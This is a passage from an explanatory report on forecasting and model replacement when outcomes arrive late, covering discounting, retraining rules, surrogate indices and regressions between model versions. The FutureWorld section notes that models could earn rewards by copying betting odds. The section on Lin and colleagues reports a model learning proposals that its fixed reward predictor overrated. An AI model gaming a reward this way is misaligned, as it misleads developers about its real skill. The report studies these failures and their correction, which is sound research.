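weeks, and *h* is the *half-life*. With λ = 0.955, the half-life is 15 weeks. An outcome that is 15 weeks older than another counts half as much, and one that is 30 weeks older counts a quarter as much.

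When the rate moves steadily, discounting is as accurate as a fixed window if its half-life is about 0.35 times the window's length. The 43-week window corresponds to a half-life of 15 weeks, and the 25-week window to one of 9 weeks. Discounting is slightly more accurate when the rate moves at random. Without delay, its typical error is then 7.6 points, compared with 8.2 for a fixed window. A fixed window is easier to explain and lets the manufacturer delete records once they leave the window.

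Discounting doesn't correct for the delay. If every outcome is 52 weeks older, every weight shrinks by the same factor and the weighted average stays the same. The manufacturer has to allow for the missing year separately, by widening its margin of error or assuming a trend.

Both methods give outcomes of the same age the same weight, even if some come from cases much more like the present ones. Suppose 160 of 200 past suppliers were German and 10 per cent of them failed, while the other 40 were Vietnamese and 25 per cent of them failed. The overall failure rate was 13 per cent. If half of today's suppliers are Vietnamese, the manufacturer can give each German case a weight of 0.625 and each Vietnamese case a weight of 2.5. This raises the estimated failure rate to 17.5 per cent but reduces the effective sample size from 200 to 128.

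Weighting by similarity corrects for a change in the mix of cases, but not for a change in the outcomes of similar cases, such as the one the steel shortage caused. The manufacturer can multiply similarity weights by a discount for age, but each adjustment further reduces the effective sample size.

### Choosing a window when nobody knows the drift

The best window depends on how fast the rate is changing, which the manufacturer usually doesn't know. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give a method that doesn't require estimating the speed of change. It starts with the newest outcome and keeps doubling the window as long as the estimates from the longer and shorter windows stay close. A large gap means conditions have probably changed, so the method stops and keeps the shorter window.

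Suppose that 30 per cent of the latest 40 contracts failed, but only 20 per cent of the latest 80. If the failure rate had been constant, the gap between the two figures would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. The 10-point gap is therefore a good reason to use only the latest 40.

Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the error of their method is at most a constant multiple of the best guarantee available to someone who knew the drift in advance. But the constant is large. For 40 contracts, their method would stop only at a gap of more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible for a failure rate. The manufacturer would have to use a stricter limit, such as two standard deviations, and give up the guarantee.

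*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) refines the approach for outcomes that fall into categories. The algorithm estimates the effect of chance from the data and compares each new window with all the shorter windows it has kept, not only the previous one. It still can't measure the drift directly, because it has only one observation from each point in time.

Both methods assume that the newest outcome reflects present conditions. If that outcome is a year old, they choose a suitable window for estimating last year's rate, but they can't detect any change since then.

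### How quickly old data loses value

Valavi and colleagues measured how quickly text loses value as training data, using Reddit posts from 2006 to 2018. They trained small versions of the language model GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from one period, then tested them on text from another. They then calculated how much text from the test period would have produced an equally good model. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text was as useful for training as 50 megabytes of current text.

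Text on some subjects lost value much faster than text on others. *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2021) fitted an exponential decline to each Reddit forum and calculated its half-life, the time it took the forum's text to lose half its value.

| Forum | Half-life of its text |
|---|---|
| History | More than 100 years |
| Relationships | 67 years |
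| Technology | 13 years |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 years |
| Politics | 4.6 years |
| World news | 3.0 years |
| Hockey | 2.8 years |

Half-lives longer than the twelve years of data are extrapolations, so the top rows show only that the text lost very little value in that period. A smooth curve also hides sudden changes. Political text from October 2012 lost most of its value around 2015, before the American presidential election, and the value of hockey text rose and fell with the season.

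These half-lives also apply only to datasets of about 100 megabytes. Old data loses a larger share of its value as the dataset grows, because a large current dataset can teach a model details that are wrong in an old one. So a company can't use a half-life measured on an archive much smaller or larger than its own.

Valavi and colleagues show that deleting the oldest data can improve a model. In principle, reducing its weight is better, since deletion is the same as setting the weight to zero. But the best weights change as the company collects more data, and a trial on a small sample tends to give recent data too little weight, so they suggest that deletion may be more practical. A company with late outcomes can delete old cases from the training set and still keep them in an archive, since they may become useful again if earlier conditions return.

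The experiments measured how well old text predicts new text. They didn't test whether a model can still learn to give accurate probabilities from old outcomes, so the manufacturer shouldn't use 8.2 years as a half-life for its insolvency records.

### Experiments with delayed labels

Researchers have also varied the delay while keeping everything else the same. In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed an image-recognition model a stream of pictures in small batches. The model classified each batch but received the correct answers 10, 50 or 100 batches later. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost because of the delay on three of the four datasets, and how much of the loss at the longest delay the researchers recovered by training on old pictures similar to the newest ones.

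| Task | Loss after 10 batches | Loss after 100 batches | Share of the 100-batch loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating where a photo was taken | 4.5 | 8.6 | 16% |
| Recognising landmarks | 7.8 | 9.3 | 87% |
| Classifying yearbook portraits | 5 | 34 | 0% |

On the first two tasks, most of the harm came from the first ten batches. Ten batches of the photo-location data are only 1,280 pictures out of 39 million, so the world can hardly have changed in that span. The harm more likely arose because pictures of the same place arrive in bursts, and a model that gets answers immediately can use one picture to classify the next. Companies whose cases don't arrive in bursts wouldn't lose this advantage.

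The yearbook portraits are closer to the manufacturer's problem, because 100 batches covered about a third of the dataset. Men's appearance changed greatly in the 1970s. The delayed model had no labelled examples of the new styles, and choosing similar old pictures couldn't supply any.

More computing power recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With the same computing budget, twelve existing methods for learning from the newest, still unlabelled pictures generally did no better than training on the late labels alone. On the landmark task, replacing the newest labelled pictures with random older ones also improved accuracy. When even the newest labels are out of date, training mainly on them can fit the model too closely to a period that has passed.

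Labels may change after they arrive. Computer-security researchers often use the verdicts of antivirus programs as labels. Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020) report in *Machine Learning (In) Security* that these verdicts may take 20 or 30 days to settle after a new threat appears. Attacks change faster than that. For example, 68 per cent of the phishing emails that Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. A developer of a malware detector therefore has to choose between recent labels that may be wrong and more reliable labels that describe older attacks.

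A newer study, *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026), found that a shorter delay doesn't always help. It tested an automatic retraining policy on streams of data such as electricity prices and sensor readings of insects, usually with a delay of 800 cases. The policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining and other interventions. Removing the delay raised the score by 1,796 on one pooled group of streams but lowered it by 21,179 on the insect data.

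This result comes from one policy with particular settings. Changing the delay also changes when the policy retrains and which new models pass its tests, so the lower score doesn't show that late information was better. But the result does mean a developer can't estimate the effect of its own delay from somebody else's data.

### Deciding when to retrain

Retraining costs money and can make a model worse, so a developer has to judge whether the world has changed enough to justify it. Katz (2026), in *Learning Debt and Cost-Sensitive Bayesian Retraining*, gives a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that the model is seriously out of date, *c* the loss from retraining it needlessly, and *w* the additional loss from waiting when it is out of date. Retraining is the better choice if

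*p* > *c* / (*c* + *w*)

Suppose retraining costs €10,000 and keeping an outdated model for another three months costs €40,000. Waiting then costs €30,000 more than retraining, so the manufacturer should retrain if *p* is above 10/(10 + 30), or 25 per cent. Katz's *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) divides the cost of retraining by the full cost of waiting, which also gives 25 per cent.

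The rule assumes that retraining solves the problem. Retraining may not solve it when outcomes arrive late, because the new model learns only from cases that have already resolved. If retraining would prevent only half of the €40,000 loss, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

In Katz's simulations, a version of the rule had lower losses than retraining every ten periods in all 24 settings with gradual change and in 15 of 24 with abrupt change. But the simulated outcomes arrived immediately, and the rule compared the model in use with one that kept learning from those outcomes. If outcomes take a year to arrive, the comparison model is also a year out of date.

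Sadeghian and colleagues include the delay in their policy. It retrains only if a detector has found a change, the model has lost enough accuracy, and labels are available for at least 70 per cent of the training cases. The new model then has to pass two trials on live cases, first on a fifth of them and then on all of them. With the standard settings, the whole process takes about 6,390 cases from the time of the change:

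| Stage | Waiting for labels | Collecting cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 800 | 1,890 | 2,690 |
| First trial | 800 | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| Second trial | 800 | 600 | 1,400 |

The process includes the label delay three times, so for twelve-month outcomes the waits alone would take three years. The manufacturer would do better to test a retrained model on old questions, with the precautions against leakage, and use live cases only as a later check.

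Caution didn't always improve results in the experiments either. When one retraining was penalized as much as one wrong prediction, retraining on a fixed schedule or after every alarm had the best score, or tied for it, on all 13 streams. The more careful policy beat both of these, and the policy of never retraining, on only four streams, and only when retraining was penalized much more heavily. On data about forest types, for example, it did so when one retraining was penalized as much as 146 to 1,706 wrong predictions.

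Sadeghian and colleagues also use two monitoring schedules, which is useful with any delay. Accuracy can't be measured until outcomes arrive, but incoming data can be checked immediately. The manufacturer can see today that more of its suppliers have loans due, even though it won't know for a year how many of those suppliers will fail. But this check can't show that the same loans have become more dangerous.

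### Which lessons last

An old case can contain several lessons that lose their value at different rates. From the foundry's file, the successor may learn that energy prices were high in 2025, that firms with loans due are at greater risk, and that a forecast of 20 per cent was too low for such firms. No study has measured how quickly the lessons from a forecaster's late outcomes lose their value, so the right-hand column of this table is conjecture.

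| Lesson | Closest evidence | Reasonable expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Current facts and topics | World-news text lost half its value in about three years | Ages fast |
| Which action works best | None of these studies measured it; the steel example is invented | Ages fast if it depends on prices or on other people's incentives |
| Which cases are riskier than others | Some models still ranked pupils well after more than a decade | Often lasts, but not after a change in rules or incentives |
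| Avoiding extreme probabilities | Training on old questions improved forecasts made in the following months | May last for years |
| Long-run failure rates | Arithmetic: one new year hardly changes a long average | Lasts as an average, but can be wrong for any one year |

Calibration depends on the model as well as the world, so the manufacturer has to work out a new correction for each successor. The standard stays the same, because forecasts of 95 per cent should come true 95 per cent of the time in any year.

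Long-run failure rates need similar care because they respond slowly to new outcomes. If 3 per cent of suppliers failed each year on average over 20 years, and 6 per cent fail in the next, the average rises only to 3.1 per cent. It is stable because it covers so many years, and that stability isn't evidence that it will forecast well in a crisis. The average is most useful for distant forecasts and for types of supplier with few recent cases.

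The manufacturer can find out how quickly its lessons go out of date by estimating each one separately for each year. In the first year of forecasts, 32 per cent of suppliers with a loan due failed, about eleven times the rate among the others. If both rates double the next year, the ratio between them will stay the same, so the manufacturer could estimate the ratio from all its years of data and the overall failure rate mainly from the latest. With only 29 failures a year, it will probably need several years to tell a real change in the ratio from chance.

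## Training while some outcomes are still pending

Suppose a developer asks a model 100 questions on 1 January, each about whether a certain event will happen before the end of the year. Thirty of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, 15 of them have happened. The other 85 questions are still pending, because those events have six more months to happen. The developer therefore knows 15 answers, all of them yes.

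As with the earlier questions about failure before 2030, training on these answers would teach the model that the answer is always yes. Grading on them is just as misleading, as the scores of two very simple forecasters show:

| Forecast for every question | Brier score on the 15 known answers | Brier score on all 100 answers after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.57 |

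Counting the pending questions as "no" causes the opposite error. Only 15 per cent of the answers would then be "yes", half the true rate.

The wording of the question determines the direction of the bias. If the manufacturer asks whether each supplier will stay solvent for a year, the early answers are all "no".

This affects a new model most. If a company asks the same number of questions every week, then after a year the answers that arrive in any one week contain the right mix of yes and no, because the no answers to questions asked a year earlier arrive alongside early yes answers to newer questions. A successor that has been in use for six months has no questions that old, so its resolved cases are all yes. The old model's record contains both answers, so the two sets of resolved forecasts aren't comparable.

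### Correcting for the missing answers

As with leakage from questions that resolve early, the simplest remedy is to wait until the year is over before using any of the answers. This removes the bias but delays all learning until January. The developer can learn something sooner by also asking the model in advance for a six-month forecast. At the end of June, all 100 of those shorter questions have an answer, 15 yes and 85 no.

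Another remedy is to model the delay. Olivier Chapelle introduced this approach in 2014 for online advertising, where a customer may buy something days or weeks after clicking on an advertisement. If the customer hasn't bought anything yet, that doesn't prove that they never will. The method fits two linked models, one for whether the event will happen and one for how long it takes. Let *p* be the probability that the event happens within the year, and *F* the share of such events that have happened by the question's present age. For a pending question,

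probability that the event will still happen = *p*(1 − *F*) / (1 − *pF*)

With *p* = 0.3 and *F* = 0.5, this is 0.15/0.85, or 17.6 per cent. The 85 pending questions then count as 15 future yes answers, which brings the total to the correct 30.

The developer can also weight each known answer by the inverse of its chance of having arrived. An event that will happen has a 50 per cent chance of having happened by June, so each of the 15 yes answers counts twice. Weighting can't make up for the missing no answers, because none could have arrived by June. To conclude that 30 per cent of the answers will be yes, the developer also has to know that it asked 100 questions.

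Weighting is more useful when both outcomes can arrive early. Suppose 100 court cases will end in 40 wins and 60 losses for the claimant. Wins tend to come sooner than losses, so after six months 30 wins and 15 losses are on record, and claimants appear to win 67 per cent of the time. If the developer knows from older cases that three quarters of wins and one quarter of losses arrive within six months, it can divide 30 by 0.75 and 15 by 0.25 to get 40 wins and 60 losses.

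| Method | Estimate at the end of June | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Use only resolved questions | 100% | Nothing |
| Count pending questions as no | 15% | Nothing |
| Wait until every question is a year old | None until January, then 30% | Time |
| Model the delay | 30% | Finished cases that show how long answers take |
| Weight by the chance of having resolved | 30% | The same, plus a count of pending questions |

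The two early estimates are less precise, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points compared with 5 at the end of the year. After six months, 15 yes answers could mean a final total of 15 if no more events are coming, or 60 if most come late. The new questions can't show which is right, but the old model's finished cases show how late events tend to come, even if nobody can run that model any more. The early estimates also depend on these delays staying the same. If a credit crisis brings failures forward, so that 24 of the 30 happen by June, doubling them gives an estimate of 48 per cent instead of 30.

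Prati and de Faria instead count each pending case using the graded model's own probabilities until the outcome arrives. Errors in those probabilities therefore carry over into the interim estimate. In the example, a model that forecast 30 per cent in January has to lower its forecast as the months pass without an event. If it still gives 30 per cent to each of the 85 pending questions, the estimated total is 40.5 instead of 30. In tests on real data, the correction in some settings recovered the share of positive cases that a model catches, but it only partly corrected other measures. The method also lets an overconfident successor influence its own grade.

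### Software defects and the choice of a waiting period

The insolvency question has a deadline, and if the supplier hasn't failed by then, the answer counts as no. Many outcomes have no such deadline. A change to software may contain a defect that nobody notices for years, so no amount of waiting proves that it has no defects.

Researchers who train models to predict software defects choose a waiting period. They label a code change defective as soon as someone finds a fault in it, and clean if nobody has found one by the end of the period. Chitsazian, Sedighian Kashi and Nikanjam (2023), in *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects*, cite a study by Cabral, Minku and colleagues in which defects took from one day to more than 11 years to find. The median was typically close to 90 days or less, and Cabral and colleagues considered 90 days a good compromise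 between correct labels and up-to-date ones.

With a median of 90 days, a 90-day wait mislabels half of the defective changes as clean. The table shows the effect of different waits if 30 of every 100 changes are defective and people find half of the remaining defects every 90 days. In the 20 projects that Chitsazian and colleagues studied, between 21 and 47 per cent of changes were defective.

| Waiting period | Defective changes labelled clean, per 100 changes | Share of "clean" labels that are wrong |
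|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 24 | 25% |
| 90 days | 15 | 18% |
| 180 days | 8 | 10% |
| 360 days | 2 | 3% |

Real errors would decline more slowly than this, because some defects take a decade to surface. A longer wait also makes the newest clean labels older. A developer can reduce the remaining errors by correcting labels when defects turn up late, which requires keeping cases after the waiting period ends.

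### Training on next-day questions

Han and colleagues largely avoid these problems by asking only about the following day. Their system, FutureWorld, collects candidate questions from 72 websites, filters out unsuitable ones, and selects 500 a day across a balanced range of subjects. One example is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85 °F on a given date.

At 20:00 the model makes four attempts at each question, searching the web at least once per attempt. The system stores the searches, results and final probability from each attempt. At 20:30 the next day, it looks up the outcomes and gives each attempt a reward equal to the negative of its Brier score. An attempt without a valid probability gets −1, the lowest possible reward. The system then uses the rewards to update the model's weights with GRPO, the training method described earlier.

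The researchers did this for eight days with three open models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. They saved each model after every day of training and tested all the saved versions, along with the originals, on the same 500 questions on the same day. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, and Brier scores and calibration improved too. Easier questions can't explain the improvement, because every version answered the same ones. The trained models also did better on five days of multiple-choice and numerical questions, which were not included in their training, and sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

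Unlike in the experiments on old questions, the models here learned from their own forecasts as the outcomes came in. The gains could still partly reflect a skill that doesn't transfer. FutureWorld lets models search prediction markets and betting odds, so a model can earn rewards by finding and copying those odds. That wouldn't help it forecast outcomes at a small foundry, because nobody offers odds on them.

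After a one-day delay, the system still couldn't retrieve an outcome for an average of 35.65 per cent of the questions over five days, or about 178 out of 500. Some events had been postponed or cancelled, and some websites hadn't yet published the result. The system discarded these questions after one attempt. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this wastes computation and loses outcomes that might have appeared a day or two later. They wait two days for outcomes in their separate benchmark. Discarding questions can also bias training. If websites are quicker to report that something happened than that it didn't, the remaining questions contain too many yes answers.

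FutureWorld avoids obsolescence by using only questions whose outcomes appear within a day. The stored answers are therefore only about one daily update old when their rewards arrive. With a delay of a year, they would be about 365 updates old, and the developer would probably have replaced the model. The one-day limit excludes slower outcomes, such as insolvency within twelve months or the success of an annual contract. Next-day questions may teach a model to search well and avoid extreme probabilities, but they mostly reward finding the latest figures. A forecast for next year depends more on long-run rates and on what might change. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

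### Early signals from the old model's finished cases

A company that can't avoid long delays can use *early signals* (also called surrogates or proxies), meaning information available soon after a decision that helps predict the final outcome. The company can learn from the old model's finished cases how early signals relate to final outcomes, then use that relation to predict the outcomes of the successor's pending cases.

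The best-known version is the *surrogate index*, which Susan Athey and colleagues proposed for experiments that are too short to measure long-term effects. The index is the expected final outcome *Y* for a case with early signals *S* and initial features *X*:

index(*S*, *X*) = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*]

The company estimates this from old cases whose outcomes it knows, then calculates the average index for each group in a new experiment.

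Suppose the manufacturer uses a late delivery in the first three months as an early signal for its annual supply contracts. As before, a contract fails if the part runs out within the year. These are the old model's 1,000 finished contracts:

| Late delivery in the first three months | Contracts | Failures within the year |
|---|---|---|
| No | 700 | 140 (20%) |
| Yes | 300 | 150 (50%) |

The manufacturer now assigns 400 new contracts at random, half to the old model and half to the successor. After three months, 30 per cent of the old model's contracts have had a late delivery, compared with 15 per cent of the successor's. The estimated failure rates are

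old model: 0.70 × 20% + 0.30 × 50% = 29%

successor: 0.85 × 20% + 0.15 × 50% = 24.5%

The successor appears to be 4.5 percentage points better, and the manufacturer has this estimate nine months before the contracts end. Its 95 per cent margin of error is about 2.6 points, against almost 9 points for a direct comparison of failures once the same 400 contracts have ended. The index gives a more precise estimate because, as *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) explains, it discards variation in the final outcome that is unrelated to the treatment. This advantage is real only if the index is valid.

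*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind Athey and colleagues' method. *Unconfoundedness* means that nothing unrecorded influenced both who got which treatment and the results, which the random assignment of contracts ensures. *Surrogacy* means that once the early signals and initial features are known, also knowing the treatment doesn't help predict the final outcome. *Comparability* means that old and new cases with the same signals and features have the same expected outcome.

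If the old model is no longer available for new contracts, the index can still estimate the successor's failure rate, but it cannot estimate how much of any improvement is due to the successor.

### How drift and a new model break the relation

World drift breaks comparability. Suppose steel becomes scarce after the old contracts end, and the failure rate rises from 20 to 30 per cent for contracts without a late delivery early on, and from 50 to 70 per cent for contracts with one. The index still uses the old rates.

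A new model can violate surrogacy even if the world stays the same. Suppose the successor asks for a large first shipment, so early deliveries arrive on time but suppliers run short of stock later. Of its contracts with no late deliveries early on, 30 per cent fail instead of 20.

| | Old model's failure rate | Successor's failure rate | Successor's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the index | 29% | 24.5% | 4.5 points |
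| True result if steel becomes scarce | 42% | 36% | 6 points |
| True result if the successor asks for large first shipments | 29% | 33% | −4 points |

In the steel shortage, both estimated failure rates are more than ten points too low, but the comparison still correctly identifies the successor as better because the shortage affects both groups. The large first shipments are more dangerous because the successor ranks higher on the index even though it is worse than the model it would replace. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the early signal but harms the final outcome.

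A hidden common cause can have a similar effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the index can mislead even if the treatment works entirely through the early signals. For example, well-run suppliers deliver on time both early and late in the year. Some of the 30-point difference between punctual and late suppliers then reflects their management, so a contract that only makes early deliveries more punctual won't produce the full 30-point gain.

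The manufacturer can test the early signal on actions that the old model chose at random. Penalty contracts failed 10 percentage points less often than standard ones. Suppose 12 per cent of penalty contracts had a late delivery early on, compared with 32 per cent of standard ones. The index would have predicted a reduction in failures of only 6 points, which suggests that penalties also help in ways that early deliveries don't show. With only 100 penalty contracts, the 4-point gap could be due to chance. Passing the test also wouldn't prove that the signal works for an action nobody has tried.

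### Early signals for forecasts

The manufacturer can also use early signals to give pending forecasts a provisional score. Suppose credit agencies downgraded 40 of its 400 suppliers within three months of the old model's forecasts. Of these 40, 18 (45 per cent) failed, compared with 11 of the other 360 (about 3 per cent). A year later, after another 40 downgrades, the manufacturer wants to compare two successor models.

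Replacing the model doesn't change how likely a downgraded supplier is to fail, provided that the forecasts don't affect the suppliers. But the provisional score can rank the successors wrongly. Suppose the first successor gave all 40 downgraded suppliers a 45 per cent chance of failure, while the second gave 90 per cent to 20 of them, of which 18 will fail, and 0 per cent to the other 20, which will all survive.

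| Successor | Provisional Brier score | Final Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 45% for every downgraded supplier | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% for half of them, 0% for the rest | 0.45 | 0.045 |

The second successor used information in the accounts that the downgrade didn't reflect, and the provisional score counts the resulting difference in its forecasts as error. A better model is especially likely to be penalized in this way. Early signals are therefore safer for checking whether a successor's average forecast is too high or too low than for judging how well it distinguishes between suppliers. The manufacturer can reduce the problem by adding details from the accounts to the index, but 29 old failures are too few to support many additions.

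### Experience from online platforms

Online companies rely heavily on early signals because most of their *A/B tests*, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users, end long before the company can see whether users stay. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared early and later results for 200 tests at Netflix. An index that used 14 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion as the effect measured on day 63 about 95 per cent of the time.

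The agreement was weaker for the tests that mattered most, those with a positive and statistically significant effect on day 63. Zhang and colleagues report recall of 79 and 65 per cent for these tests, so relying on the index would have missed at least a fifth of the changes worth launching. The tests also covered a delay of only nine weeks.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* covers a longer delay. It used a surrogate index to choose treatments for individual customers, then checked the results against 18 months of actual revenue. After the first month, the estimated effects were indistinguishable from the actual ones. Choosing treatments to maximise revenue over the first one to six months brought no detectable improvement over the company's existing practice. An early signal can therefore help predict a long-term outcome even when it is a poor target to maximise.

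*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that effects rarely change from good to bad over time, or the reverse. The exceptions often involved content quality. When Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones, users spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. When it stopped penalising clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users, those users were more active by most measures after one month but less active after two years. A successor model that gives better advice could likewise look worse at first.

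The participants also found that complicated indexes seldom predict a long-term outcome better than its short-term version does, such as when this week's activity is used to predict activity in six months. They named exceptions, including rare one-time events and radical changes to a product. Both could apply to the manufacturer, since insolvency is a rare one-time event and a new-generation successor may be a radical change.

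Participants trusted relations learned from past experiments more than those learned from ordinary records, but few platforms have run enough long experiments to learn from. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment. The manufacturer should therefore let the 400 contracts run their full term even if it adopts the successor after three months.

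### A predictor that became less reliable as the model learned

The problem gets worse when a developer trains the successor to score well on predicted outcomes. Lin, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* in October 2026. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, to propose changes to the design and training of small language models. Testing a proposal requires training a small model, and the researchers estimate that testing all 25,600 proposals in a typical training run would cost more than $16 million.

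They therefore used GPT-6 Sol to predict each proposal's result. The predictor's weights never changed, but it could read the results of 100 real experiments. Its predictions served as rewards for the model that made the proposals.

In one version, the predictor kept the same 100 results throughout. It put two proposals in the right order 72% of the time after 16 training steps but only 37% after 128, when guessing would give 50%. By then, training was reinforcing proposals that were worse than the alternatives. The model had learned to make different proposals, including some that the predictor overrated, while the small models had stayed the same.

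In the other version, the researchers recalibrated the predictor after steps 16, 40, 64 and 96. Each time, they ran real experiments on 31 to 38 of the model's current proposals that the predictor rated highly, and added the results to what the predictor could read. Accuracy was still 0.61 after 128 steps.

The two versions ended up with different proposals, so the researchers also had the predictor score the recalibrated version's proposals twice, with and without the added results:

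| Training step | Accuracy with the original 100 results | Accuracy with the added results |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 128 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The proposals in each row are identical, so the added results account for the difference.

A proposal to change how much text a small model processes before each update of its weights shows how the error grew. The original predictor gave it a reward of between 0.7 and 1.25, but its real value was about −1.46. With the predictor left unchanged, the share of proposals for that family of small models that made this change rose from about 30 to 79 per cent by step 64. In the recalibrated version, the researchers tested seven such proposals in the first round and found that five did harm. The share then fell to 8 per cent.

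Choosing which proposals to test mattered as much as testing them. When the researchers recalibrated with randomly chosen proposals, they tested none with this change in the first round. On one group of small models, this gave an average improvement of 10.8 thousandths of a bit per byte (a measure of prediction error) after 96 steps, compared with 17.1 when they chose highly rated proposals. A fixed predictor with 100 additional random results achieved 14.8. All three versions used 200 real experiments. Even with the best version, 39 per cent of the final proposals for this group made the small models worse.

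A manufacturer that trained a successor to avoid late deliveries in the first three months could cause the same kind of failure. The successor might learn to favor large first shipments, which the index would reward. Lin and colleagues could correct such errors during training because their experiments took less than two hours each on average, but the manufacturer would need a year for every round. It is therefore safer to use the index to compare a few finished successors than as a training reward. If the manufacturer does train on it, a short run is less risky than a long one.

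### Monitoring during the wait

A company can also watch for signs that its pending forecasts are going wrong. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested three kinds of indicator on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud dataset, adding artificial changes and simulating waits of 30 to 180 days for the outcomes. Together, the indicators detected every change in the kinds of transaction, but they missed changes in how transactions related to fraud when the transactions themselves looked the same. Fraudsters exploit this weakness by making new schemes look like ordinary purchases.

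Some monitoring tools estimate accuracy from a model's own probabilities. For example, if the successor gives each of 100 suppliers a 20 per cent chance of insolvency, the tool predicts 20 insolvencies. Solozobov warns that these estimates become unreliable when the relation between cases and outcomes changes, because the probabilities are no longer calibrated. The estimates then usually make the model look better than it is.

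Early signals can reveal some changes that don't show up in the inputs. If suppliers' accounts look the same as last year but twice as many suppliers are downgraded within three months, the same accounts probably now carry more risk. The manufacturer would learn this nine months before the forecasts resolve. But the agencies may have become stricter, so the manufacturer should look at several signals, such as missed payments and late deliveries.

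The manufacturer can then ask the successor to revise its pending forecasts. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (Awad and Sengar, 2026) tested a similar procedure with 15 conventional classifiers on 12 data streams. Each classifier kept a queue of pending cases and predicted them again after learning from 100 more labels. This recovered accuracy lost to the delay when the data were changing, but made no difference when they were stable.

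Awad and Sengar also tested *oversampling*, which gives a rare outcome more weight in training, often by creating artificial examples of it. A developer might use it when only 29 of 400 suppliers have failed, but artificial failures modelled on old cases can reinforce a pattern that no longer holds. Oversampling detectably improved on repeated prediction in only one of the tests on real data.

The manufacturer should keep the original forecast alongside the revised one, because it needs the original to measure how well the successor forecasts twelve months ahead.

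## What an old model's record says about its successor

By September 2026 the manufacturer knows how a year of the old model's forecasts turned out, but it has no record for the successor. A reasonable first guess is that the successor has the same strengths and weaknesses but is somewhat better overall, because successive versions often share training text and methods. This guess can still be badly wrong about particular cases and about how far to trust the successor's probabilities.

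### How a higher average can hide new errors

Suppose the manufacturer gives both models the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and accuracy rises from 80 to 85 per cent.

| | Successor right | Successor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The successor corrected 90 of the old model's errors but wrongly answered 40 questions that the old model had got right. The averages show only the net gain of 50. The averages would be the same if the successor had made no new errors, or if all 150 of its errors were new.

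Researchers call the 40 cases *negative flips* or *regressions*. Published rates are hard to compare because their denominators differ. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides by all cases, which gives 4 per cent in this example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases the old model got right, which gives 5 per cent. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also reports the share of the successor's errors that are new, which would be 27 per cent in this example.

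New errors can do disproportionate harm because users may not catch them. If the purchasing department has learned that the old model is reliable on German foundries, it has probably stopped checking answers about them.

### Regressions between language-model versions

Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Replacing Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, by 2.1 percentage points. Yet Qwen3 gave wrong answers to 365 (29 per cent) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. On school mathematics problems, it missed only 31 of the 1,196 that Qwen2.5 had solved.

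Each model answered each question once, so some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, dealt with this by asking each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Between the same two generations of Qwen, scores rose by more than measurement noise could explain on 15.3 per cent of the questions and fell by more than noise could explain on 12.7 per cent. On half of the questions that changed, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by nine or more, so luck can't explain most of the losses.

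Cacioli also checked how well single answers reveal such changes, using two versions of Llama. About a quarter of the changes seen in single answers were within the noise, and about 42 per cent of the reliable changes did not show up in them. These figures are rough because the paper's counts for the Llama pair are inconsistent. The losses were also in different subjects, with Qwen3 getting worse at law and Llama 3.1 at physics, although both improved on average.

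These are small models, but commercial ones regress too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) had models judge whether documents were relevant to a search. Switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0 per cent of the correct judgments with one set of instructions and 11.5 per cent with another. The manufacturer wrote its instructions for the old model, so it should try adapting them before attributing new errors to the successor.

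Minor updates aren't necessarily safer than major ones. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found regressions in text classifiers even after very slight changes to training, and *MUSCLE* (2024) found more of them when the new version improved less. *MUSCLE* also describes a training method that reduces these regressions while keeping most of the gains.

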